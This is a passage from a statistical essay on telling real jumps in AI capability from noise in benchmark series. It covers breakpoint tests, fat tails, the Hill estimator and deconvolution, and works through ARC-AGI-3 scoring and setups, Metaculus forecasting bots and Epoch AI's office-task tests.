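nostalgebraist draws a similar conclusion and asks whether Anthropic's acceleration was simply the 2024 change in training methods arriving late. METR's tentative estimate is that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

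The baseline also matters for policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this review, believes Anthropic has crossed that threshold. The AECI result alone can't settle the question, because its interval includes 2 and METR warned that Anthropic's slow earlier growth may have inflated the ratio.

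### Running the test

The forecaster should choose the rule for the breakpoint before looking at the scores. The best choice is a date from outside the series, such as the release of the first reasoning model. If no such date exists, the forecaster can search for one but should fix the range of dates, the first model in the series and the minimum number of releases after the break. The fit should allow for a jump as well as a new slope:

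score = a + bt + jD(t) + c × max(0, t − T)

D(t) is 0 before the break and 1 afterwards, j is the size of the jump and c is the change in slope. With only one or two models after the break, the data can't separate j from c.

To estimate the false-alarm rate, the forecaster next simulates a thousand or more histories with the real release dates, a steady trend and realistic values of q and s, and runs the whole test on each, including any search for the break date. The threshold should be a ratio that only 5% of these histories exceed. In the example with a q of 7, the average gain in the second half would have to be nearly four times that in the first to exceed it, even with the break date fixed in advance. Repeating the simulation with histories in which the rate of progress doubles shows how often the test would detect a real acceleration of that size. If it would rarely detect one, a negative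 result is only weak evidence against an acceleration.

The forecaster should then refit the series without each benchmark in turn. Removing one benchmark can have little effect if related ones remain, so the forecaster should also try leaving out whole groups, such as all the coding benchmarks, and each company's models.

The last check is for changes in discrimination. The forecaster selects older and newer benchmarks with similar discriminations, estimated without a strong penalty, and refits the index with one common discrimination value for all of them. The selection must come first because forcing a common value on the full set would treat the more discriminating new benchmarks like the old ones and so create the acceleration that the check is meant to detect.

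## Estimating the odds of a large jump from a noisy history

Even when the trend is steady, a single release can score far above it. Measurement error makes moderate jumps look more common than they are, and it can hide the fat tails (a higher share of extreme changes than in a normal distribution) that make very large jumps possible.

In the worked example for separating noise from true change, observed changes have a variance of 25, of which 18 comes from errors in the two scores and q = 7 from true shocks. If changes are normally distributed with the raw variance, a rise of 10 points above the trend is two standard deviations and should happen in 2.3% of releases, or about one in 44. With variance q, the same rise is 3.8 standard deviations (10/√7) and should happen in 0.008% of releases, or about one in 13,000. Overstating the variance by a factor of 3.6 therefore overstates the odds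 by a factor of almost 300.

The gap is also wide over longer periods. Over 12 releases, a forecaster who multiplies the raw variance by 12 gets 300, but the true variance is 12 × 7 = 84 because errors in the scores do not accumulate. Using the true variance lowers the estimated chance of finishing at least 30 points above the trend from about 4% to 0.05%. A forecast of the measured score, rather than of capability, should add the error variance of the first and last scores once, which gives a variance of 102 and a chance of 0.15%.

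Noise also puts false jumps in the historical record. About half of all histories with 30 changes would contain at least one measured rise of 10 points above the trend, but only 0.2% would contain a true rise of that size.

### Fat tails that noise hides

These figures assume that true changes are normal. The usual measure of fat tails is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution:

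excess kurtosis = average of (change − mean)⁴ / variance² − 3

Two common alternatives to the normal distribution have fatter tails. The Student-t distribution is also bell-shaped, and its tails get fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. A jump mixture combines many ordinary changes with a few drawn from a much wider distribution. In the table, the Student-t has five degrees of freedom. In the jump mixture, 95% of changes have a standard deviation of 2 points and the other 5% have a standard deviation of 8 points. Both distributions have the same variance as the normal distribution with q = 7.

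| Distribution of changes | At least 10 points above trend | At least 15 points | At least 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, raw variance of 25 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| Normal, q = 7 | 0.008% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Student-t, q = 7 | 0.23% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Jump mixture, q = 7 | 0.53% | 0.15% | 0.03% |

If the Student-t distribution is right, the raw normal estimate of the odds is ten times too high for a 10-point jump but three times too low for a 20-point one. The two estimates agree at about 18 points. A forecaster who ignores both noise and fat tails can therefore overestimate the odds of moderate jumps while underestimating the odds of extreme ones.

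Fat tails matter less over many releases, because sums of independent changes move closer to a normal distribution. For a 10-point rise in one release, the jump mixture gives odds 67 times those of a normal distribution with the same variance. For a 30-point excess over 12 releases, the mixture gives a probability of 0.22%, about four times that of the normal distribution.

Measurement error makes fat tails hard to see in the data. Independent normal noise increases the variance but adds no excess kurtosis of its own, so:

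observed excess kurtosis = true excess kurtosis × (q / total variance)²

Here the multiplier is (7/25)², or about 8%, so the Student-t's excess kurtosis falls from 6 to 0.5 and the jump mixture's falls from 10.5 to 0.8. With 30 changes from a normal distribution, the estimate of excess kurtosis has a standard error of about √(24/30), or 0.9, so either fat-tailed history could easily look normal. As a rough guide, a forecaster would need about 430 changes for the Student-t's value to be two standard errors above zero, and about 140 for the jump mixture's.

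Ceilings also hide part of the tail by cutting off the largest changes, and averaging across benchmarks makes it thinner. Averaging 20 benchmarks with independent changes of similar size divides the excess kurtosis by 20, so the jump mixture's 10.5 falls to about 0.5, and any noise would lower it further. A jump that affects every benchmark at once would still show up in the average.

### Fat tails that noise creates

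Errors of different sizes can produce fat tails when true progress has none. Suppose 90% of scores have a standard error of 1 point and the other 10%, perhaps from very small tests, have a standard error of 10. Each error is normal, but the pooled errors have an excess kurtosis of about 22:

3 × (0.9 × 1⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁴) / (0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 10²)² − 3 ≈ 22

If the true changes are normal with a variance of 7, the observed changes have an excess kurtosis of about 6.4, slightly above that of a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. A forecaster who gave every score the same standard error could therefore conclude that progress itself has fat tails. To correct for this, the forecaster can subtract the trend from each observed change and divide the result by that change's expected standard deviation, √(q + s₁² + s₂²). If the fat tails disappear, differences in standard error probably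 caused them.

Nonlinear scoring has a similar effect. On the logistic curve with a discrimination of 2, steady progress produced two gains of 38 points, with much smaller gains before and after them. If capability rises in 30 equal steps centred on the test's difficulty, the changes in score have an excess kurtosis of about 8.

An unmarked change in the test setup can also make large jumps look more common than they are. If new agent software raised scores by a lasting 8 points, it would add one apparent jump, three times the standard deviation of true changes, to a history of 30 changes. Counting that jump gives a rate of 3.3% per release, about 25 times the rate under a normal distribution.

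Revising a test can stretch its scale as well as shift it. Costa compared seven models on METR's Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 and found that differences in the logarithm of the horizon were about 1.2 times as large on the newer version, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Multiplying the true changes in the worked example by 1.2 would raise the odds of a 10-point jump elevenfold, to about 0.09%. A forecaster should therefore define the future jump on the same version of the test as the past changes.

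### Jumps in share prices

Financial economists have had a similar problem for decades, with far more data. A price can make a lasting jump, but it can also appear to jump because of trading noise or a misreported trade. *Fact or friction* (Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij, 2014) reviewed earlier estimates of how much price variation comes from jumps. Models that assumed constant volatility put the share above 20%, and as high as 96% for one exchange rate. In those models, jumps were the only possible source of fat tails, so periods of high volatility counted as jumps. Later models that let volatility change usually gave lower estimates.

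Christensen and colleagues then measured the jump share using every trade in a set of stocks, stock indexes and currencies from 2007 to 2011. Prices sampled every five or 15 minutes gave a jump share of about 10%, in line with earlier work, while the full record of trades gave just over 1%. Most of the apparent jumps were bursts of rapid but continuous movement. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, for example, the S&P 500 futures price appears to make several very large jumps on a five-minute chart, but hardly any when every trade is visible.

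Their equation for an observed price resembles the measurement equation for a benchmark:

observed price = underlying price + trading noise + occasional outlier

When the underlying price jumps, later prices keep the change, whereas an outlier disappears at the next trade. The method Christensen and colleagues tested averages neighbouring prices, which removes most of the noise and the outliers but leaves the jumps. They ran it on simulated prices with 40,000 observations per path. When they added a jump that made up 20% of the total variation on average, the method estimated the jump's contribution almost exactly. When they added an outlier of the same size, it correctly found no extra variation.

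AI forecasters can't copy this method directly, because a benchmark series has a few dozen releases rather than thousands of trades. Testing each release repeatedly can partly compensate by reducing the noise around each point. But it can't show what happened between releases, so rapid but gradual progress inside a company may look like a jump from outside. For some purposes the distinction doesn't matter. Christensen and colleagues note that a trader who checks prices once an hour can experience a burst of volatility as a jump. A government that sees only released models is in much the same position.

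The size of the smallest detectable jump also depends on the type of noise. *Jump detection in high-frequency order prices* (2024) shows that smaller jumps can be detected in order prices when the errors all lie on one side of the underlying price than when they lie on both sides. Some benchmark errors are one-sided too, since a crashed server usually lowers a score. But luck with the questions and answers can raise or lower a score, so taking the highest score from many runs would not safely remove the error.

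### Why a power law doesn't solve the problem

In a power-law tail, the chance of a change larger than x falls as a fixed power of x:

chance of a change above x ≈ C × x^(−ν)

C is a constant, and a lower exponent ν means a fatter tail. A Student-t distribution has a power-law tail with ν equal to its degrees of freedom.

In theory, normal measurement error doesn't change the exponent of a power-law tail. *Regularly Varying Functions* (Jessen and Mikosch, 2006) proves more generally that adding a variable whose tail becomes negligible by comparison leaves the exponent the same. A normal tail falls faster than any power law, so sufficiently large observed changes almost always come from large true changes.

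However, "sufficiently large" can mean larger than any change in the record. In the worked example with Student-t shocks, noise alone is more likely than a true shock to exceed any threshold below about 14 points. Observed rises above 14 points would occur only about once in 300 releases, so a typical history would contain no changes large enough for the theoretical result to help.

The usual way to estimate the exponent is the Hill estimator, which uses only the k largest changes:

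1/ν ≈ (1/k) × sum of ln(each of the k largest changes / the kth largest)

Suppose the four largest rises above trend are 12, 8, 7 and 6 points. The estimated exponent is 3.5. If a lucky error had added 6 points to the largest, making it 18, the estimate would be 2.6. That one error would more than quadruple the implied frequency of 30-point jumps relative to 6-point ones. Even without errors, the estimate would be very uncertain, since its standard error is roughly ν/√k, or half the exponent when there are four values.

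Kim and Kokoszka (2020), in *Consistency of the Hill Estimator for Time Series Observed with Measurement Errors*, showed that the Hill estimate still approaches the right value in long series if the errors have thinner tails than the true data. Kim and Kokoszka (2022), in *Asymptotic and finite sample properties of Hill-type estimators*, tested how small the errors must be in practice by simulating samples of 500 and 2,000 values with a true exponent of 2 and checking how often 95% intervals contained it. Errors had little effect as long as their standard deviation was no more than 2% of that of the data. In the worked example, the noise in each change has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, which is 160% of the 2.6-point standard deviation of the true changes.

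The choice of k can matter more than the noise. Kim and Kokoszka applied four methods of choosing k to the times between traffic anomalies on 28 internet links, with 247 to 603 observations per link. On eight links, the four 95% intervals had no value in common. On one link with 603 observations, the estimated exponent ranged from 1.3 to 5.3. Rounding errors in these data were too small to explain the disagreement.

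The Hill estimator also can't show whether a power law is the right model. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) points out that it always returns a positive value, even for data such as log-normal samples that have no power-law tail. *Trimming the Hill estimator* (2017) reports that small disturbances in the largest values can badly bias the estimate, and proposes leaving out the most extreme ones. Trimming works well if those values are errors, but in a benchmark series the most extreme value may be the only real jump, and trimming would remove it.

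These results also depend on how errors relate to true changes. *Shape without scale* (2026) discusses conditions under which the largest noisy values follow the same pattern as the largest true ones. It notes that when those conditions do not hold, the patterns can differ under some forms of dependence between errors and true changes. Such dependence is plausible in AI testing, because a new kind of model often arrives with new agent software and a larger computing budget.

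### Why removing the noise takes so much data

A forecaster could try to recover the whole distribution of true changes from the observed ones, without making assumptions about the tail. Statisticians call this deconvolution. If the noise is normal, its effect on the shape of the distribution is very hard to undo, even though its variance is easy to subtract.

Normally distributed noise blurs the distribution and shrinks narrow features the most. With the noise in the worked example, a ripple in the true distribution that repeats every 10 points keeps 3% of its height in the observed distribution, and one that repeats every 5 points keeps less than a millionth. To restore them, the forecaster has to multiply the first by 35 and the second by about 1.5 million, which magnifies sampling error by the same factors.

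*On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problem* (Fan, 1988) extends a result by Carroll and Hall for normal errors and derives the fastest rate at which any method's estimate can improve as data accumulate. With normal noise, the error shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of the sample size n, even for tail probabilities. If the density of true changes has two bounded derivatives, a common smoothness assumption, the error in a tail probability shrinks like (ln n)^(−1.5). Reducing that error to an eighth of its size at n = 30 would take about 30⁴, or 810,000, observations, while the same reduction for an ordinary average would take 1,920. *Adaptive Posterior Convergence Rates in Bayesian Density Deconvolution with Supersmooth Errors* (2013) shows that a flexible Bayesian method can reach the best possible rate, which is still logarithmic.

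These rates describe worst cases in very large samples, so they may be too pessimistic when noise is low. van Es and Gugushvili (2008), in *Asymptotic normality of the deconvolution kernel density estimator*, cite exact calculations by Wand in which deconvolution performed well with reasonable sample sizes when the noise variance was not too large compared with the true variance. One of their own simulations used 1,000 observations and a ratio of noise variance to true variance of 1%. In the worked example, the ratio is 18/7, or 257%, and there are about 30 observations. Careful testing could lower the ratio, but the number of releases would still limit the number of observations.

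### Fitting the model

Since the data can't determine the shape of the tail, the forecaster has to assume some possible shapes and show how much the answer depends on them. The procedure starts from the scores, because neighbouring changes share an error. The model estimates true shocks and measurement errors together, using:

- a separate standard error for each score, from repeated runs and the number of questions
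- a term for every known change of setup or test version
- a small chance of a very large temporary error, such as a grading bug
- a normal, Student-t or jump-mixture distribution for the true shocks

The standard errors should come from outside the series where possible, and scores at a ceiling or floor should enter as bounds.

The forecaster then compares how well the three distributions predict releases left out of the fit. The most likely result is a tie, which doesn't justify choosing the normal distribution for its simplicity, because models that fit ordinary changes equally well may still give odds of a 10-point jump that differ by a factor of 67. A jump mixture is also easy to misuse, because any single outlier can be fitted as its own class of event. The forecaster can reduce this risk by setting limits on the frequency and size of jumps before looking at the scores.

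The table shows the chance of a 10-point rise above the trend in one release for different values of q. The shapes of the Student-t and jump mixture stay fixed, and only their scale changes.

| True variance (q) | Normal | Student-t | Jump mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| 7 | 0.008% | 0.23% | 0.53% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The 95% interval for q ran from zero to about 15, so a fair report would put the odds between almost zero and about 1%, with 0.01% to 0.5% at the central estimate of q. Even the 1% figure is less than half the raw estimate of 2.3%. For a 20-point jump, the raw estimate would not be a safe upper limit, because both fat-tailed estimates exceed it at the central value of q.

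### Simulating the whole process

The fitted model still leaves out some of the steps between capability and a published series. The forecaster can check their combined effect with artificial histories in which the true odds of a jump are known:

1. Draw true changes from one of the three distributions and add them to a steady trend, using the real release dates.
2. Convert capability to scores with each benchmark's scoring curve, including its floor, ceiling and any faulty questions.
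3. Add random errors of the right sizes, including errors shared between models, and the known changes of setup.
4. Apply the same selection rules as in the real series, such as keeping only records or dropping saturated tests.
5. Recalculate the index and fit the model exactly as for the real data.
6. Compare the estimated odds with the true odds, and repeat a thousand or more times for each set of assumptions.

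Simulations show how often the procedure finds a fat tail when the shocks are normal, and how often it misses one when they come from a jump mixture. If the estimated odds are usually three times too high in the simulations that most resemble the real history, the forecaster should correct for that and widen the range.

The forecaster needs to define in advance what makes a history produced by a model resemble the observed one, such as a similar variance, a similar correlation between neighbouring changes and a similar largest change. The forecaster can then discard models that almost never produce such histories and report the odds of a large jump under each of the others. A single average would hide the disagreement between models, and its value would depend heavily on the weight given to each.

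### What 30 releases reveal about a 1% event

Suppose a certain kind of jump has a 1% chance of occurring at each release, and tests always detect it. A history of 30 releases has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of containing no such jump. Finding none rules out little, because the 95% upper limit on the rate is still about 10% per release. If the history contains exactly one, the 95% interval runs from 0.08% to 17%.

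It would take about 300 releases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such jump, and about 800 to estimate how often such jumps occur to within a factor of two. Measurement error makes both figures larger.

Combining benchmark series adds less evidence than the same number of independent scores would. Ten series of 30 changes contain 300 changes, but if all ten benchmarks tested the same models, a breakthrough in one model may appear in every series. The benchmarks can also share errors. In the record that Costa audited, 52 of 71 main quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the 71 results were equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources.

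Because the record contains so few large changes, much of the estimate has to come from judgment about what causes them. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits separate growth curves to basic model abilities and to reasoning, and concludes that the forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning. In a jump mixture, the jump rate represents that expectation, and a history with only one such breakthrough barely constrains it. The forecaster should state the assumed rate and show the odds for several values. If ordinary shocks almost never reach the threshold, as with the 10-point rise in the jump mixture above, doubling the jump rate roughly doubles the odds.

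## Judging a single reported jump

Someone with a single striking result and no long history of scores to fit can still narrow down its causes by asking six questions. The easiest to answer come first, and each answer makes the later ones easier to interpret.

| Question | What "no" suggests | What "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the gain larger than the error of the difference? | Chance could explain it | Setup, scoring or leaked questions |
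| Did both models have the same setup? | Tools, memory or spending may have raised the score | One setup can suit some models better than others |
| Does the gain persist under a graded score? | The scoring rule magnified a smaller gain | The model may have practised this kind of task |
| Do other tests of the same skill show it? | The gain is narrow, or the test has a flaw | The tests may share a format that developers train for |
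| Were the questions new to the model? | Memory could explain it | The model may have trained on similar questions |
| Does it carry over to work outside the test? | The gain may depend on test-like conditions | Other kinds of work may not benefit |

If the answer to one of these questions is "no", the jump is usually still real, but smaller than reported or more limited in what it shows. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's jump in time horizon was concentrated in a few tasks but was probably real.

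### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI on problems ordinary people can solve. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by playing. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives a top score of 0.5% for frontier models at the launch in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

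The score depends on how many moves a model needs. For each level it finishes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this rule:

level score = (human moves / model moves)²

The human figure is the median number of moves among first-time players who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many moves scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level has 1/15 of the weight and the last has 5/15. A model that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 67% on the game. Beating the human figure adds a small bonus to a level's score, but no game score can exceed 100%. ARC Prize tests frontier models on 55 unpublished games, and the total score is the average over all of them.

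The squaring exaggerates gains only mildly. Cutting the number of moves by 1% raises a level's score by about 2%, whereas exact-match scoring magnifies gains much more on long tasks. Without the squaring, and leaving aside the bonus, a total would lie between the published score and its square root. That range is 0.5% to 7% for the best model at launch and 70% to 84% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so squaring can't have created the jump.

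The order of the levels distorts the score more, because a model that gets stuck on one level never reaches the next. Suppose a model solves each level it reaches with probability p, and plays solved levels as efficiently as the median person. Its expected score on a five-level game is:

(p + 2p² + 3p³ + 4p⁴ + 5p⁵) / 15

If p is 50%, the score is 12%. Halving the failure rate three times raises the score to 37%, then 62%, then 79%, almost the same surge as in the 20-step example. The assumption about efficiency is reasonable for recent models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

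Reversing the formula gives the chance per level that each score on the standard setup implies:

| Model | Score | Gain in points | Implied chance per level | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – | 7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1 | 16% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 6 | 42% | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22 | 70% | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 33 | 88% | 1.1 |
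| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 16 | 94% | 0.7 |

The gains in points grow from 1 to 33, but the gains in log-odds hardly change until the last one. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change". In log-odds, it was about as large a step as each of the three before it, although the steps came quickly, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra all appearing between 9 July and 2 September. The calculation is crude, since real games have at least six levels and the first is deliberately easy. It also can't show how fast models were improving before the launch, when nearly all of them would have scored close to zero.

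### Error, setup and real gain on ARC-AGI-3

Random error explains very little of the rise since March. ARC Prize runs each model only once, but because every game score lies between 0% and 100%, the standard error of a 70.3% total over 55 games is at most √(0.703 × 0.297 / 55), or about 6 points. The rise from the launch scores is more than ten times that error.

Error matters much more in comparisons between the latest models. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 8.7 points on the standard setup, but the standard error of that difference could be as high as 8 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's 7.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could also be due to chance. A paired comparison, game by game, would reduce the error and might distinguish the models.

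A change of setup explains a large part of the rise in the most famous figures. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's models at 7.78% in July and 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points, without labelling the setups. The July score used the standard setup, which keeps only the notes a model chooses to write down. The September score used the adapted setup, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. GPT-6 Astra, the new model, scored 62.7% on the standard setup, so the model accounts for 55 of the 92 points and the change of setup for the other 37.

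The split changes somewhat if the effect of the two features is measured on the older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. If the effect would be the same 25 points on the unpublished games, the new model accounts for 67 points of the rise. Most of the rise came from the model under either split, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far.

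Reasoning effort also affected scores much more in the standard setup than in the adapted one. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at all six effort levels. With the standard setup, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. It may have scored higher with reasoning off than at low effort because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its notes, which carry over to the next move.

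Even the standard setup has changed. Around the time of its Opus 4.8 test, ARC Prize reworded the prompt to invite models to carry information forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort. Its testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost about $26,000. If the limit cut earlier models' runs short, some of the later gain came from higher spending. A change to the scoring rule in April added only about half a point, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

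OpenAI argues that testers should use the memory features its models have in real products. ARC Prize replied that a shared setup makes the comparison fair, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both setups. Scores with the product's memory features better show what customers will get, while scores from the shared setup go back further, so they are more useful for measuring progress. Setups that researchers build around particular games are poor guides to either. One such setup raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

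### Similar tests and possible practice

The benchmarks most closely related to ARC-AGI-3 can't confirm the jump because models have nearly saturated them. Between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose only from 92.5% to 95.0%. Results from Slay the Spire, a commercial strategy game, give better support. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

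Scores on broader measures rose much less than the score on ARC-AGI-3. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports ECI scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. At the usual pace for reasoning models, the score would have risen about 2 points over those eight weeks, and the extra 2 points are within the error of these scores. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 3 points on its software index.

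Leaks of test questions are hard to rule out completely. ARC Prize sends the unpublished games to the companies' servers under agreements not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some leakage is possible. It also checks whether scores on the public and unpublished games converge. That check requires knowing which set is harder, and ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier, while its testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones are consistent with the technical report. The check stops working once a model scores close to 100% on both sets.

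Practice on similar games is a more likely explanation than a leak. ARC Prize believes that developers' training data covered the earlier ARC tests well, whether on purpose or not. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct number code for the colours although the prompt didn't include it. ARC-AGI-3's designers made the unpublished games unlike the public ones to reduce this problem, but a developer could still generate thousands of new games for training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, which gained much less on Witness, a private puzzle test. ARC Prize attributes the ARC-AGI-3 gain to stronger logical reasoning.

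Simple memorisation is a poor explanation for the scores, because a model that had memorised solutions should not lose 37 points when the tester discards its reasoning. The rise on the standard setup, from under 1% to between 63% and 79%, is therefore mostly a real gain in playing unfamiliar games of this type. People outside the companies don't know how much of the gain came from practice with similar games.

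### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. About a year earlier, they had led by 20 points. The intervals for the first five rounds come from *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the interval for the last round follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

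| Round | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

The bots have improved by 19.8 points since Q2 2025, with a standard error of about 5.4, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain. But Q2 2025 was the bots' worst round, so starting there makes the improvement look larger. Measured from the average of the first four rounds, the gain is 14.2 points, or about three and a half standard errors. The further 1-point gain between spring and summer 2026 is well within the error.

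A tie also doesn't prove that the bots and professionals are equal, since the summer interval allows for a professional lead of almost 7 points, about a third of the earlier gap. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

Each round uses new questions about future events, so no model can have memorised the answers. Because both teams answer the same questions, most differences in difficulty between rounds cancel out. However, some rounds may contain more questions on which all competent forecasters would give nearly the same probability. If half the questions in a round were like that, a 20-point gap between the teams would shrink to about 10, even if neither team's skill had changed.

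The entrants change too. Metaculus had 173 bots in spring and 274 in summer. The bot team consists of the highest finishers, which favours lucky entrants, especially in a larger field. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1, so the tie depends on selecting the top finishers. Bot makers also switch models and rewrite their software between rounds. The series therefore tracks the best bots entered, not the progress of one model. Running one unchanged bot in every round would help to show whether scores rose because bots improved or because the questions got easier.

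In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supported the main finding with a different test, comparing models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Together, the two tests make it likely that models have improved a lot since mid-2025. They don't show whether the improvement came in a single jump, because Metaculus reports no round between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, and steady monthly gains would have produced the same results in those two rounds.

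### Work outside the test

Epoch AI's test of models on its own work shows why the last check needs separate evidence. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

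In November, Epoch AI tested their successors. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither model met the employee standard, though the two were roughly tied for the lead on the ECI. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. If the tasks and grading were the same in both rounds, Fable improved by 17 points in one release, while GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve on these tasks despite its higher score on ARC-AGI-3.

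With only 11 tasks, the 17-point gap between the two models is uncertain. If the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference has a standard error of 6 points, and the gap is clearly larger than chance would explain. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 9 points and the result is borderline.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) gives a different order. On its 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but was weak at software engineering. Fable 5.2's lead at Epoch AI therefore doesn't show that it is better at work tasks in general.

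Hong and colleagues give reasons why benchmark scores diverge from useful work. Many benchmarks compare new models with older ones instead of with people, most contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them. Office tasks also require a model to find the relevant background and choose its tools. An employer deciding whether a reported jump matters should run the old and new models on a sample of its own tasks, with graders who don't know which model did the work.
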